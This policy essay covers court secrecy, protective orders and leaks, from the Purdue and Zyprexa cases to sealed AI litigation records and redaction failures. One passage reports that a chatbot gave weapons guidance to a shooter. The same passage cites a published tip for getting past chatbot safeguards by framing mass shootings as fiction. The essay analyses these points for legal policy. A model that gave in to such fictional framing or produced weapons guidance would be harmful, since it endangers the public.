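For a long time nobody knew how often court secrecy concealed hazards. In 1991 Arthur Miller, an authority on civil procedure, wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* that claims about hidden hazards rested mainly on anecdotes and that no data existed. Opponents of reform have cited the article ever since.

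In 2017, Reuters reporters set out to collect data on sealed filings in federal court. Levine and Girion (2019), in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion*, told a House subcommittee that they started with 3.2 million civil suits filed between 2006 and 2016 and used machine learning to search 90 million docket entries for sealed filings. They found that judges had allowed some sealing in at least 65% of product liability cases.

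That number alone proves little, because some records, such as medical records, are sealed for good reason. The reporters took the 115 largest groups of federal product cases from the previous 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 individual claims, and spent several months reading the dockets. They worked out what the sealed papers were about from unredacted passages and from descriptions in other public filings. They counted a case only when the sealed material clearly concerned health or safety.

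Judges had sealed safety information in 55 of the 115 cases, according to Claims Journal (2019), an insurance trade publication that carried the Reuters story. In 85% of those 55 cases, the judge gave no explanation. In at least 31 of the 115, judges had sealed entire legal arguments about the strength of the evidence, although real trade secrets seldom fill a whole brief. A second article in the series, Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), blames corporate lawyers for turning protective orders into a formality over the years.

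This is good evidence that judges often ignore their own rule. A judge who gave no reasons may still have had some, but the rule requires judges to state them. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out state courts and every case in which the public papers gave no clue about the sealed ones.

The count of cases with sealed evidence is much weaker evidence of harm. The reporters mostly had not read the sealed material, so a case with one routine side-effect report would count the same as a case in which a company had hidden a lethal defect. The reporters also say that hundreds of thousands of people died or suffered serious injuries after judges sealed evidence in a handful of cases. Some of those people would have taken the drug or driven the car even if the evidence had been public, and nobody knows how many.

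However, a few individual cases are hard to explain away. From the early 1980s, one judge after another sealed evidence that the trigger of the Remington 700 hunting rifle could misfire. In 2014 a Missouri judge refused to seal it, and the documents showed that Remington had known about the defect since the late 1940s. By 2014, nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the defect. Remington recalled the rifles only after the documents became public.

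### Purdue's sealed memos

The opioid suits show how this kind of secrecy arises without anybody really deciding on it. In 2001, West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue Pharma over its painkiller OxyContin. It accused the company of telling doctors that one dose gave steady relief for 12 hours and that the drug was less addictive than others. Purdue handed over thousands of pages under a protective order. When Purdue asked Judge Booker Stephens to dismiss the case, the state used some of those pages in its reply, and the two sides agreed to file them under seal.

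In 2004 Stephens ruled that the evidence could convince a jury. Purdue settled almost immediately for $10 million, and the evidence stayed sealed. Stephens told Reuters that he had sealed it "because both sides agreed and asked me to". According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), at least 16 other judges let Purdue's internal documents be sealed without explanation in suits filed between 2001 and 2007.

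Everybody in the courtroom had a reason to accept secrecy. The state's chief deputy attorney general said that agreeing to it got the state the evidence without a long fight. Jeremy Fogel, a former judge who ran the Federal Judicial Center, said overburdened judges are "all too happy" when quarreling lawyers agree on something. No lawyer there represented the patients, who had the most to lose.

In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* reported from leaked copies of the records that OxyContin often wore off early, and that when doctors complained, Purdue's sales staff told them to prescribe stronger doses. Reuters notes that 245,000 people died of opioid overdoses in the 12 years between the sealing and the leak. That total includes heroin and other companies' pills, and earlier publicity might have prevented only a small part of it. In a public case in 2007, three Purdue executives had pleaded guilty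 over the company's misleading marketing and the company had paid $600 million, yet OxyContin sales still passed $2 billion the next year. But that case was about how easily people could abuse the pills, whereas the sealed records concerned whether the drug worked as advertised for ordinary patients, which would probably have mattered more to prescribing doctors. Purdue calls it misleading to suggest that it used court secrecy to withhold safety information.

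A smaller episode in Mississippi is harder to defend. Philip Thomas, the lawyer for a nurse who had taken OxyContin, received more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records and wanted to send 21 documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Purdue objected, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed that the documents were confidential trade secrets. The law forbids the FDA to reveal trade secrets, so Purdue's competitors would have learned nothing. Purdue told Reuters that the agency already had "all or most" of the documents, so it is hard to see what the objection was protecting.

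Kentucky's suit against Purdue went much the same way as West Virginia's until STAT, a health news site, asked the court to unseal the records. The state had sued in 2007 and settled for $24 million in December 2015, with the records under seal in Pike County. A judge granted STAT's request in May 2016, but Purdue appealed, and the records stayed closed until the state's supreme court declined to hear the case in August 2019. By then ProPublica and STAT had published a leaked copy of one of the most important documents in the file, the deposition of Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue.

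STAT won at every stage of its effort to unseal court records and still waited more than three years. AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so a company that loses this slowly has kept its records secret for nearly as long as it wanted.

### The Zyprexa papers

David Egilman, a professor of family medicine at Brown University, acted without waiting for a judge. He was an expert witness for people suing Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug, who said the company had played down the risk of weight gain and diabetes. About 30,000 suits were before Judge Jack Weinstein in Brooklyn, whose protective order let the plaintiffs' lawyers share Lilly's confidential documents with experts who signed a promise to obey it. Egilman first tried to rewrite the promise, then signed it, and the law firm that had hired him sent him about half a million documents.

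Like the New York authors' order, Weinstein's required anyone who received a subpoena for the documents to notify their owner and give it a chance to object. Egilman contacted Alex Berenson, a reporter at *The New York Times*, who put him in touch with James Gottstein, a lawyer and patients' advocate in Alaska. The Second Circuit's *Eli Lilly &amp; Co. v. James B. Gottstein* (2010) gives the dates, all in 2006:

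- On November 28 Egilman told Gottstein by phone that he had alarming documents under a protective order and would need a subpoena to release them.
- On December 6 Gottstein joined an unrelated guardianship case in Alaska, without knowing whether the patient had ever taken Zyprexa. Within hours he sent Egilman a subpoena for documents on Zyprexa and 14 other drugs, due on December 20. Egilman faxed a copy to Lilly's general counsel, but told neither the company's trial lawyers nor the firm that had hired him.
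- On December 11 Gottstein sent a second subpoena that allowed earlier delivery. Egilman told nobody about it.
- On December 12 Egilman began sending the files, and Gottstein passed them on to associates at once.
- On December 13 the law firm told Egilman not to produce anything until a court had ruled. It did not know that he had already started.

The *Times* then ran a series of front-page articles based on the documents. The subpoenas probably had no legal force, since they came from an Alaska state court and Egilman lived in Massachusetts.

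Lilly went to court within days. In February 2007 Weinstein issued an injunction that ordered Gottstein to return the documents and stop distributing them. Having looked at a sample, he found that many would embarrass Lilly and that they also revealed trade secrets and research plans. But he would not order websites to take their copies down. A court probably could not "effectively enforce an injunction against the Internet", he wrote, according to EFF's *Judge Rescinds Injunction Against Wiki, Other Websites*. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, represented somebody who had posted links to them.)

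Gottstein appealed, arguing that Lilly had marked documents confidential in bad faith, and lost in August 2010. The Second Circuit said that bad faith would not have entitled anyone to ignore the order, which included a procedure for challenging a marking. In a *Statement of Jim Gottstein Regarding 2nd Circuit Decision on the Zyprexa Papers* (2010), Gottstein said he was disappointed and believed he had acted properly. Egilman had agreed in 2007 to pay Lilly $100,000.

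In January 2009 Lilly agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor and pay $1.415 billion for promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses. Prosecutors would very likely have reached this result without Egilman's leak, though Reuters recounts the two events one after the other, which could suggest that the leak led to the settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion to Resolve Allegations* traces the civil part of the settlement to four suits by former Lilly sales representatives, the earliest filed in 2003. The guilty plea was about marketing the drug for dementia in the elderly. The leak let doctors and patients read what Lilly had said privately about weight gain while they were still deciding whether to use the drug.

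People on both sides of the argument about AI secrets can use this case. It is alarming for AI developers because a well-qualified expert broke a signed promise within weeks of finding an accomplice, and the judge could not undo the breach. Fines and contempt are a weaker deterrent to people who think lives are at stake than to people who want money, and someone reading an AI company's safety tests might well think lives are at stake.

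Levine and Girion draw the opposite lesson, that automatic secrecy drives conscientious people to leak. An expert with a quick, lawful way to show a regulator the worst documents has less reason to leak them through a contrived subpoena, as happened in Alaska. If they are right, marking fewer documents confidential would better protect the truly dangerous ones. The evidence is only a few cases, but their view fits what Egilman did later. When he became convinced that Purdue was misleading doctors, he went to court to get the evidence released. He withdrew in 2012 because the judge seemed hostile, and later regretted it.

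### Where the pills went

The biggest victory for open records in the opioid litigation came partly because the plaintiffs in the national suits were about 1,300 cities, counties, tribes and other public bodies, which have to answer requests under state records laws.

The plaintiffs in the national opioid litigation wanted data from ARCOS, a federal database in which drug makers and distributors must report every shipment of controlled drugs down to the pharmacy. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which runs the database, objected. Judge Dan Polster ordered it to hand over the data, finding that sales figures more than three years old carried no competitive risk and that the agency's worries about law enforcement were unsupported. A protective order limited access to the litigants and law enforcement.

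*The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper then asked three of the counties for their copies of the data. This time Polster accepted the kind of argument he had earlier rejected, that the data was confidential business information and sensitive for law enforcement. According to Courthouse News, he said releasing it would "eviscerate" his order and that discovery is a private process meant to help the parties prepare for trial or settle.

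On June 20, the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019) reversed the trial judge. The court ruled that he had abused his discretion by denying the newspapers access, and it threw out his orders letting the parties file papers under seal. Bloomberg Law's *Washington Post Wins Right to Access DEA's Opioid Database* (2019) reports that the reason was that nobody had shown "good cause" for the secrecy. One of the three judges dissented in part. The data was public within a month, and the *Post* calculated that 76 billion prescription pain pills had been distributed in the country from 2006 through 2012 (CNN, 2019).

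Polster had a respectable reason for secrecy. He wanted a quick settlement so that towns could get money for treatment, and companies hand over papers more readily when they trust the court to keep them private. But his handling of the data also supported the other side's view of him, because he let only the lawyers see it after writing that it would show how and where the epidemic grew.

If a state attorney general sued an AI company, anyone could request the documents the company had produced, as with the counties. Records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, but whether any exemption would cover a list of prompts for weapons advice depends on the state. So an order in such a case should address records requests explicitly. The Sixth Circuit's ruling doesn't forbid this, as long as the company can show good cause for the particular documents.

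### Sunshine laws

Some states have tried to stop litigants from deciding what stays secret. The best-known law of this kind, Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990, bars judges from issuing an order that conceals a "public hazard" or information people could use to protect themselves from one. It also voids any agreement with that effect, including a settlement. Journalists can challenge violations in court. When a company claims that a document should stay secret, the judge reads it privately and must release any part about a hazard that is necessary or useful to the public. The act protects trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with the hazard.

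The act would apply awkwardly to the imaginary test report on a chatbot's weapons advice. It defines a hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. After an attack, the victims could argue that the chatbot qualifies. A model that had failed the same tests but had not yet hurt anyone would probably fall outside the definition, although a warning would be most useful at that stage. The list of prompts is information about the hazard, so a judge might feel bound to release it. The better reading is that the judge could release the failure rate and withhold the list, because nobody can use a list of working prompts to protect himself.

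The act governs Florida's state courts, but most of the big AI suits are in federal court. Members of Congress introduced a federal version over several decades but never passed it, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *We must reform the law to force corporate documents into the public*, whose author worked on the bill as a Senate staffer. Reuters blames corporate lobbying for the bill's failure.

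A milder alternative is to write exceptions into secrecy orders so that lawyers can pass safety records to regulators. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, advised judges on how to write such exceptions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did the same. The highway agency opened an investigation into Goodyear motor-home tires in December 2017, and said it could do so partly because an Arizona judge had allowed the release of the company's records. The FDA has issued no such advice and says it already has the tools it needs.

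A clause like this would have given Thomas an answer in Mississippi. It has little commercial cost for a company, while a sunshine law would have to pass a legislature first.

### AI companies and the same rules

So far judges in AI cases have mostly sided with openness. In Georgia the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an accused embezzler. The court sealed part of the record in November 2024. The following spring a technology law clinic at New York University asked it to lift the seal, and neither Walters nor OpenAI objected. The *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted the request because nobody had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. The papers had been secret for about five months and would presumably have stayed secret if the clinic had not asked.

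A few months later OpenAI asked to keep parts of some filings in the New York copyright litigation out of the public record, saying they contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats". The filings were about whether OpenAI had to preserve ChatGPT's output. Magistrate Judge Wang denied the request on July 1, 2025, along with a similar one from the publishers (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025)). If companies make claims like this in routine motions, judges will learn to discount them, even when the danger is real.

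Judge Corley's decision of December 3, 2026 on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations is a better test because some of the material was plainly dangerous. OpenAI and Altman, who is also a defendant, cited three grounds for keeping the logs sealed: British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation into the shooting, and the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages.

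Corley was not persuaded, The Canadian Press reports. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. No person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the requests were filed. OpenAI had not shown that the federal law applies to ChatGPT. Corley also denied a request by the plaintiffs to black out possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the suits.

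The judge kept the weapons guidance out of the release and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing it under seal.

With these redactions, campaigners for open courts got almost everything they could ask for, and the information that most worried people concerned about danger stayed sealed. But this material was unusually easy to sort, because anybody can recognize instructions for a bomb and chat logs come in short pieces. Many judges would see no harm in a table showing which of a model's safeguards fail most often, or in a paragraph on how much extra training it takes to make the model stop refusing. The redactions may not cover everything sensitive in the logs either. *Mother Jones* reported a tip on getting past the safeguards, which was to present mass shootings as fictional, and that is not weapons guidance in the ordinary sense. Sealing it now would do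 little good, because the trick is old and the magazine has printed it.

### What an attacker could use

Drug cases are a poor guide to AI cases because the documents in them rarely help anyone commit a crime. Lilly's papers on weight gain could embarrass Lilly, help its competitors, and lead patients to ask for a different drug, but nobody could use them to hurt a stranger. The same is true of the documents about the rifle trigger and the old shipment records. A judge who released too much in those cases risked harming a company, so "when in doubt, publish" was a sensible rule.

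In the opioid cases, the closest parallel to a jailbreak was crushing the pills. OxyContin released its narcotic slowly, and crushing a pill gave the user the whole dose at once. Prosecutors accused Purdue of lying about how easy this was. A memo describing the method would have warned doctors and could in theory have taught users, but users had already worked it out, so secrecy would mainly have kept the information from doctors and regulators. Similarly, users find many chatbot jailbreaks and post them online, so a company that seals records of them after an attack is mostly protecting its reputation.

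A dangerous-capability evaluation can be different, because the report may quote dangerous instructions. Evaluators may have spent months getting a model to explain a step in making a pathogen that most people could not work out alone. Publishing that answer would help a few people do something terrible without helping anyone else protect themselves. It would still be unsafe to publish after the model was fixed, because the biology would still be correct.

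Most of the case for open courts holds despite this objection. The public mainly needs to know whether the company ran the test, how badly the model did, who saw the result and why the company launched it anyway. People can learn all of that without seeing the prompts or the model's answers. The exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed a good deal about how OpenAI approved its launches without giving an attacker anything useful.

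The harder problem is trust, because the company that wrote the report will be the first to propose which lines are dangerous. In the drug cases, companies stretched "trade secret" to cover sales scripts, and judges let them. AI companies could stretch "dangerous" the same way, and outsiders would find that harder to challenge, because few reporters or plaintiffs' lawyers can tell whether a paragraph about a virus would help someone make the virus or only embarrass the company. This is the best reason to be wary of a special category for dangerous AI information, and it calls for a judge to read the passages, with an independent expert if necessary.

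In the drug cases, the FDA had seen trial results before it approved Zyprexa and OxyContin, and court files still held information that doctors needed. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so a court file may be the only place outside the company where its test results exist. Sealing those results would do more harm than it did in the drug cases. The exception made for the car-safety regulator is therefore also worth copying. A protective order could let the plaintiffs' lawyers send an unredacted report to a government body that tests AI models, without publishing the parts that would help an attacker.

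## How protected material has escaped from court cases

People who trust protective orders and people who want something stronger disagree partly about how often the protections fail. In the Zyprexa litigation, an expert deliberately leaked Eli Lilly's documents, but most of the other known failures were accidents or break-ins. Since 2025, judges have also begun to worry about people pasting confidential documents into chatbots.

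### Apple's license terms

The best-documented accidental leak happened during the patent fight between Apple and Samsung. Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, wrote a report analyzing Apple's confidential license agreements, including those with Nokia and Ericsson. The protective order allowed only outside lawyers and experts to see the license terms, so Samsung's staff could have only a copy with the terms blacked out.

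In March 2012 a junior associate at Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was redacting a document late at night and missed some of the confidential terms. The firm put the document on a file server and emailed download instructions to more than 90 Samsung employees. Eventually more than 200 people who had no right to see the terms received them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) describes what happened next, much of which involved people who noticed the problem and kept quiet.

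In December 2012 the same associate spotted the mistake and told a senior associate and a partner. The senior associate asked a Samsung lawyer to delete the latest copy and did nothing more. Two weeks later the firm sent Samsung a corrected version, along with an email chain showing where to find the secret terms in the old one. The corrected version still contained some of Ericsson's terms in a different section. The protective order required anyone responsible for a leak to tell the owner's lawyers "immediately," but nobody told Apple or Nokia.

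Nokia learned of the leak from a Samsung executive, Seungho Ahn, during a negotiation. According to Nokia's Paul Melin, Ahn recited the terms of Apple's license in June 2013, said he had learned them from his lawyers, and added that "all information leaks". Ahn later claimed that he had been guessing from public information and only pretending to be sure. Nokia went to court on July 1. Quinn Emanuel admitted the breach to Nokia on July 16 but did not tell Apple's lawyers until August 1.

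Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal read more than 20,000 pages to work out what had happened. He punished Samsung for passing the report around so widely and the law firm for its silence, but he did not punish the missed redaction, because he thought such mistakes "almost certainly do happen each and every day". The firm's founder, John Quinn, had described it in court as "650 lawyers wide and 1 lawyer deep", and Grewal thought this was the problem. Nobody had checked the redactions a second time or kept track of what the client had received.

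But Grewal was not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations. Ericsson had told Samsung its own terms, and another law firm had used public filings and press reports to write Samsung a memo on Nokia's terms. He rejected the harsher penalties that Apple and Nokia wanted, such as barring Quinn Emanuel for ten years from representing anyone against Nokia. Samsung and Quinn Emanuel had to pay what the two companies had spent investigating them, $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple.

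The companies then argued for another year over whether Apple and Nokia could read Samsung's emails about the leak, which Samsung said were privileged. Judge Lucy Koh ruled against Samsung in the *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015), more than three years after the original mistake. During the dispute, Samsung asked to seal some exhibits in case Apple or Nokia considered them confidential. Four days later, it publicly filed the same 961 pages unredacted. Neither Apple nor Nokia had filed anything in support of sealing the exhibits, so perhaps the pages did not contain much sensitive information.

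### Files that only looked redacted

In 2023, Microsoft accidentally made unredacted files public during the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) lawsuit to stop it from buying the game maker Activision Blizzard. The judge had told the two sides to supply a public set of the exhibits. Microsoft sent a link on September 14, and the court posted the files on its website. According to Gematsu's *Xbox FTC leaks* (2023), there were more than 120 documents. One of them, "PX7011 (Redacted).pdf", had unredacted files attached inside it, which anyone could open with an ordinary PDF reader.

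Users of ResetEra, a video game forum, were the first to notice Microsoft's Xbox leak. According to GeekWire, the material they found included details of the next Xbox console, planned acquisitions and a possible new model for late 2024. Meyer (2023) imagined the mood at the company's headquarters in *Microsoft’s massive Xbox leak is an error for the ages*.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who now has the Tumbler Ridge cases, wrote in a September 19 order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that the court had taken down all the exhibits. She ordered the parties to send a new set, with a written certificate that they had reviewed the files and found only public information. Every outside company whose information appeared in the exhibits also had to sign. The gaming press had already reported the plans widely, and the order imposed no penalty.

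Sony had made a similar mistake in the same case. Somebody blacked out its figures with a marker pen, but they were still legible in the scanned pages. GeekWire reports that one figure put the number of PlayStation owners who play only *Call of Duty* at about a million.

In April 2025, at the antitrust trial in which the FTC was trying to break it up, Meta showed slides containing other companies' confidential data. Reporters at The Verge found that they could easily remove the redactions. Daring Fireball's *Meta Botches Redaction of Slides in Antitrust Trial* (2025) explains that Meta had laid shapes over the text in a PDF and left the text underneath. The slides showed, for example, that 88% of the iPhone users in a survey used Apple's Messages and 38% used Facebook Messenger.

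Gizmodo's *Meta Pissed Off Everyone With Poorly Redacted Docs* described the exposed information as not very important, but lawyers for Apple and Snap called the redaction mistake "egregious" in court. Apple's lawyer said Apple might not be able to trust Meta with internal information again. Nobody seems to have reported a penalty. According to AppleInsider, Snap's lawyer suggested that Meta would have been more careful with its own data. That may be true, but Microsoft and Sony have exposed their own data in court cases.

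In the most recent accident, Meta mistakenly gave plaintiffs unredacted copies of an AI training contract, drafts and negotiating emails. Under the contract, Fox, the media company, licenses multimedia content to Meta. Fox is not a party to *Kadrey v. Meta* or the related suits, but the plaintiffs in some of them wanted the contract, and Fox says that everyone had agreed on a redacted version. PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026) summarizes the dispute as of October 7, before any ruling.

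Fox wants the plaintiffs to destroy the copies. It says the price is competitively sensitive. It also says the price is irrelevant because the court has already ruled that a market for licensing AI training content does not matter to the case. The plaintiffs have set the copies aside but refuse to destroy them. They argue that the price shows what Meta saved by pirating their works, and they offer to let only outside lawyers see the copies.

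This leak has done little harm so far, since the only people known to have the papers are lawyers whom the court can punish. But it shows how hard it is to take a document back. Rule 26 has a procedure for recalling privileged documents produced by mistake, but that procedure does not cover documents that are only commercially valuable.

Fox, Nokia, Ericsson, Google and Snap were not parties to the cases in which somebody else exposed their information, and neither was Apple in the FTC's case against Meta. An AI developer could easily be in the same position, because its cloud provider, the laboratory that tests its models and the companies that build products on them all hold some of its secrets, and any of them can be sued.

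### Break-ins at the courts

Sealing a document hides it from reporters and competitors, but a copy normally stays on the federal courts' electronic filing system, where lawyers upload court papers. In January 2021 the courts' administrative office disclosed an "apparent compromise" of that system during the SolarWinds hack, which hit several federal agencies. Courts then told lawyers to file "highly sensitive documents" on paper or on a secure electronic device. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) notes that individual courts defined the phrase differently, so a document that needed paper filing in one city might not need it in another.

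Hackers attacked the federal courts' case management system again in 2025. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), published that August, gave no details beyond "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature". Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a foreign adversary had targeted sealed documents about espionage, fraud and money laundering in at least three regional circuits. *The New York Times* reported that Russia was at least partly responsible. Judiciary officials noticed the latest activity around July 4, but Bloomberg News later reported that Russian government hackers had been in the system for years. The hackers exploited weaknesses related to those used in the earlier attack.

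At least 14 federal courts changed their filing rules in 2025, including those in Manhattan and San Francisco, which have many of the largest AI lawsuits. The Eastern District of Virginia, which handles many national security cases, went furthest and told lawyers to file every sealed document on paper. In September the federal courts' administrative office introduced a system that lets lawyers upload sealed papers but lets nobody open them electronically. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that this let some courts relax their rules, including Maryland's, which went back to electronic filing for sealed papers in criminal cases.

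Nobody has said publicly that the hackers took anything from an AI case. The reported targets would mostly interest a spy agency for reasons unrelated to AI, though one of Bloomberg Law's sources said they included sealed documents in other types of cases. Sealed briefs from the AI copyright suits were presumably on the same system. Sealing protects a company from bad publicity, but filing the papers may have put a copy in a system that a foreign intelligence service is already searching.

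Hackers also attack state courts and court contractors. In October 2026, hackers stole personal data on 1.3 million people from Arizona's court system after someone clicked a link in an email (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Arizona court hack leads to theft of over 1 million American's data*). The same month, an attack disrupted the system that BAE Systems, a contractor, runs to send notices for every federal bankruptcy court (U.S. Courts, 2026, *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations*). BAE says the attackers took no data (Greig, 2026, *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*).

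Law firms are probably easier targets than courts, and they hold far more discovery material, since most of it never reaches a court. Hackers have broken into law firms before. In 2016 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three traders with hacking law firms to learn about planned mergers before they were announced. Those secrets belonged to the firms' own clients, but firms often keep documents from the other side of a lawsuit on the same kind of network. There is no public example of hackers taking an AI company's papers from an opposing law firm.

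### Discovery papers in a chatbot

Lawyers increasingly use AI to search and summarize discovery, and people without lawyers use it to understand their own cases. Some ordinary chatbots keep what users type and may train later models on it. Two federal judges set limits on this within five days of each other in March 2026.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, people living near a chemical plant in Kansas say its emissions made them ill. The protective order already restricted the use of AI tools with confidential documents. The defendant companies asked the judge to bar everyone from putting any discovery material into a public AI tool, even documents not marked confidential, and she agreed on March 25. *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) reports that the residents objected that the ban would raise their costs, that it violated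 their free-speech rights and that the danger was speculative. The court found that they had not shown any extra cost and that both sides could still use secure, private tools.

Her main reason was that nobody can realistically get information back from a public tool that keeps learning from it. This is a bit too strong, because a chatbot doesn't normally learn from a conversation during it. The developer may save the conversation and train on it later, and can delete it until then. Even after training, a model is unlikely to repeat a passage it has seen only once. The saved copy is probably the larger risk, and it can't always be deleted. For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep ordinary users' deleted ChatGPT conversations because of the publishers' lawsuit in New York. A confidential memo pasted into ChatGPT could in principle have ended up as evidence in that case.

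In *Jeffries*, the companies pointed out that the government counts the chemical sector as critical infrastructure, and the judge treated this as part of the good cause for her order. This may be the more important part of the case, because at least one court has now accepted that harm to people outside the case can justify tighter discovery rules. An AI developer would need to argue the same about a list of weapons prompts.

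The other ruling, *Morgan v. V2X*, came from Colorado on March 30 and covers only confidential information. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, quotes the clause in full. Nobody may put such information into an AI platform unless its provider's contract:

- forbids it to store or use the information to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to pass the information to anyone else, except where the service cannot work otherwise, and then only under equally strict terms;
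- lets the user have the information deleted on request.

Anyone who relies on these terms must keep written proof of them. The judge wrote her own clause after rejecting a proposal from each side. She thought the plaintiff's proposal, which would have allowed any "secure, closed-circuit environment", addressed hackers but not what the provider itself might do with the data. She recognized that her version would rule out most free and cheap AI tools. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* points out that this burdens people without lawyers most. A company could therefore stop a poor opponent from using AI on nearly all of its material by marking it confidential, and the judge warned both sides against marking too much.

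The *Morgan* terms leave a gap when the documents belong to an AI company, because they do not depend on who the provider is. Lawyers suing OpenAI might reasonably review its files with Anthropic's Claude under a business contract that meets every condition, which would put OpenAI's internal papers on a direct competitor's systems. The New York authors' order bars experts with ties to a competitor, so it would be odd to apply a looser rule to software that a competitor runs.

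Other courts have tried blunter rules. In 2025 a federal court in Minnesota barred the parties in one case from uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. One in Washington State allowed only tools whose providers had agreed to be covered by the protective order, which Bush thinks few will do. Most protective orders from before mid-2025 do not mention AI. Their general ban on disclosure to outsiders may already cover AI tools, but few courts have decided whether it does. Neither March ruling settled what happens to somebody who breaks a clause restricting AI use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026).

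The danger that a secret will get out because a lawyer put it into a chatbot is so far mostly a prediction. There is no well-known case of this happening, and the residents in *Jeffries* complained that the companies had no concrete examples.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Nobody knows what share of protective orders are broken, or how often a breach does harm. When lawyers follow an order and destroy the files at the end, they tell the other side, but no court or agency adds up the results. Grewal wrote that a firm like Quinn Emanuel needs no safety net 99.99% of the time, but the percentage was a figure of speech.

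The count of breaches is just as poor, because most of the known ones came to light by luck. If Ahn had said nothing, Apple might never have learned that its terms had spread widely within Samsung. Quinn Emanuel had known about the faulty redaction for months. Even after Nokia went to court, the matter nearly ended quietly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co. Ltd. et al* records that Nokia withdrew its motion after reaching an agreement with Samsung that was supposed to fix the problem. The public knows the details because Apple then filed its own motion.

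Grewal had to read 61 briefs and more than 50 hours of testimony, and he still could not tell whether Samsung had used the figures. Few victims would pursue a leak that far, and a smaller company might well accept an apology.

Protective orders have had a handful of famous failures among a very large number of cases, but the failures we know about may only be the ones that drew attention. That possibility is especially worrying for AI, since neither a competitor nor a government hacker would advertise a stolen training trick. Still, the known failures do not show that great harm is common. For example, the Xbox leak embarrassed Microsoft, and Meta's slides annoyed some lawyers.

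None of these accidents involved source code that experts had to read on an offline computer. The leaked material was an expert report, trial exhibits, slides and a contract, all of which people routinely email and upload during a case. This is weak evidence that the strict rules for source code work, since far fewer people handle it, but it suggests that an AI company's leaks are more likely to come from documents that circulate this way.

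### What better drafting could fix

Leaks from bad redactions are the easiest to prevent. A protective order could require the owner of a secret to approve every redacted copy before anyone else gets it. Apple had explicitly approved the redactions in other expert reports but never in Teece's, so this rule would very likely have stopped the leak. Corley's certificate serves the same purpose for trial exhibits, if the judge asks for it before the files go online. The order could also say that redacting means deleting the text and any attached files, not covering them up. It could extend the recall procedure for privileged documents to any secret that somebody produces by mistake, which would help outsiders like Fox.

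Clauses about AI tools should also work fairly well, because most people who paste a document into a chatbot probably mean no harm and will stop if a rule forbids it. An AI developer would want to add a ban on tools run by its competitors.

Stricter wording would do less to stop lawyers from staying silent after a leak. The order in the Apple case already required them to give notice "immediately", yet the law firm took nearly seven months to tell Nokia and even longer to tell Apple. A lawyer who reports a mistake risks a motion for sanctions, so it might help to promise leniency to those who report within a day or two. Grewal's decision not to punish the first mistake is a step in that direction. If lawyers also had to report leaks to the judge, someone could eventually count them.

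A protective order can't make the courts' computers secure, but lawyers can put less sensitive material on them. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises companies to describe trade secrets in general terms in their briefs, to black out parts of exhibits that they file under seal, and to arrange with the court to submit the rest on paper or secure devices. Some courts have procedures for highly sensitive documents that can cover trade secrets a thief could easily exploit. A list of weapons prompts with no commercial value might not meet every court's definition, so the company should ask early. An order can also require a law firm to encrypt its files, which makes a break-in harder but not impossible. It would do little to stop people who are determined to leak, as Zyprexa's critics were, because they have already decided to break the order.

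The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. A few pages of model weights would be useless, since a thief needs the whole file, and no one would email hundreds of gigabytes by accident. But an algorithmic insight might fit in a single paragraph. Apple's license terms were only a few figures, so Ahn could have recited them in a meeting, and nobody could prove where he got them. A competitor using a stolen training method could similarly claim to have guessed it from published research.

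The Xbox files were on the court's website for less than a week, but some curious gamers still found them. Dangerous test results are short, and the person who finds them doesn't need to be an expert in AI.

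## What regulators and shareholders can demand, and how well they keep it

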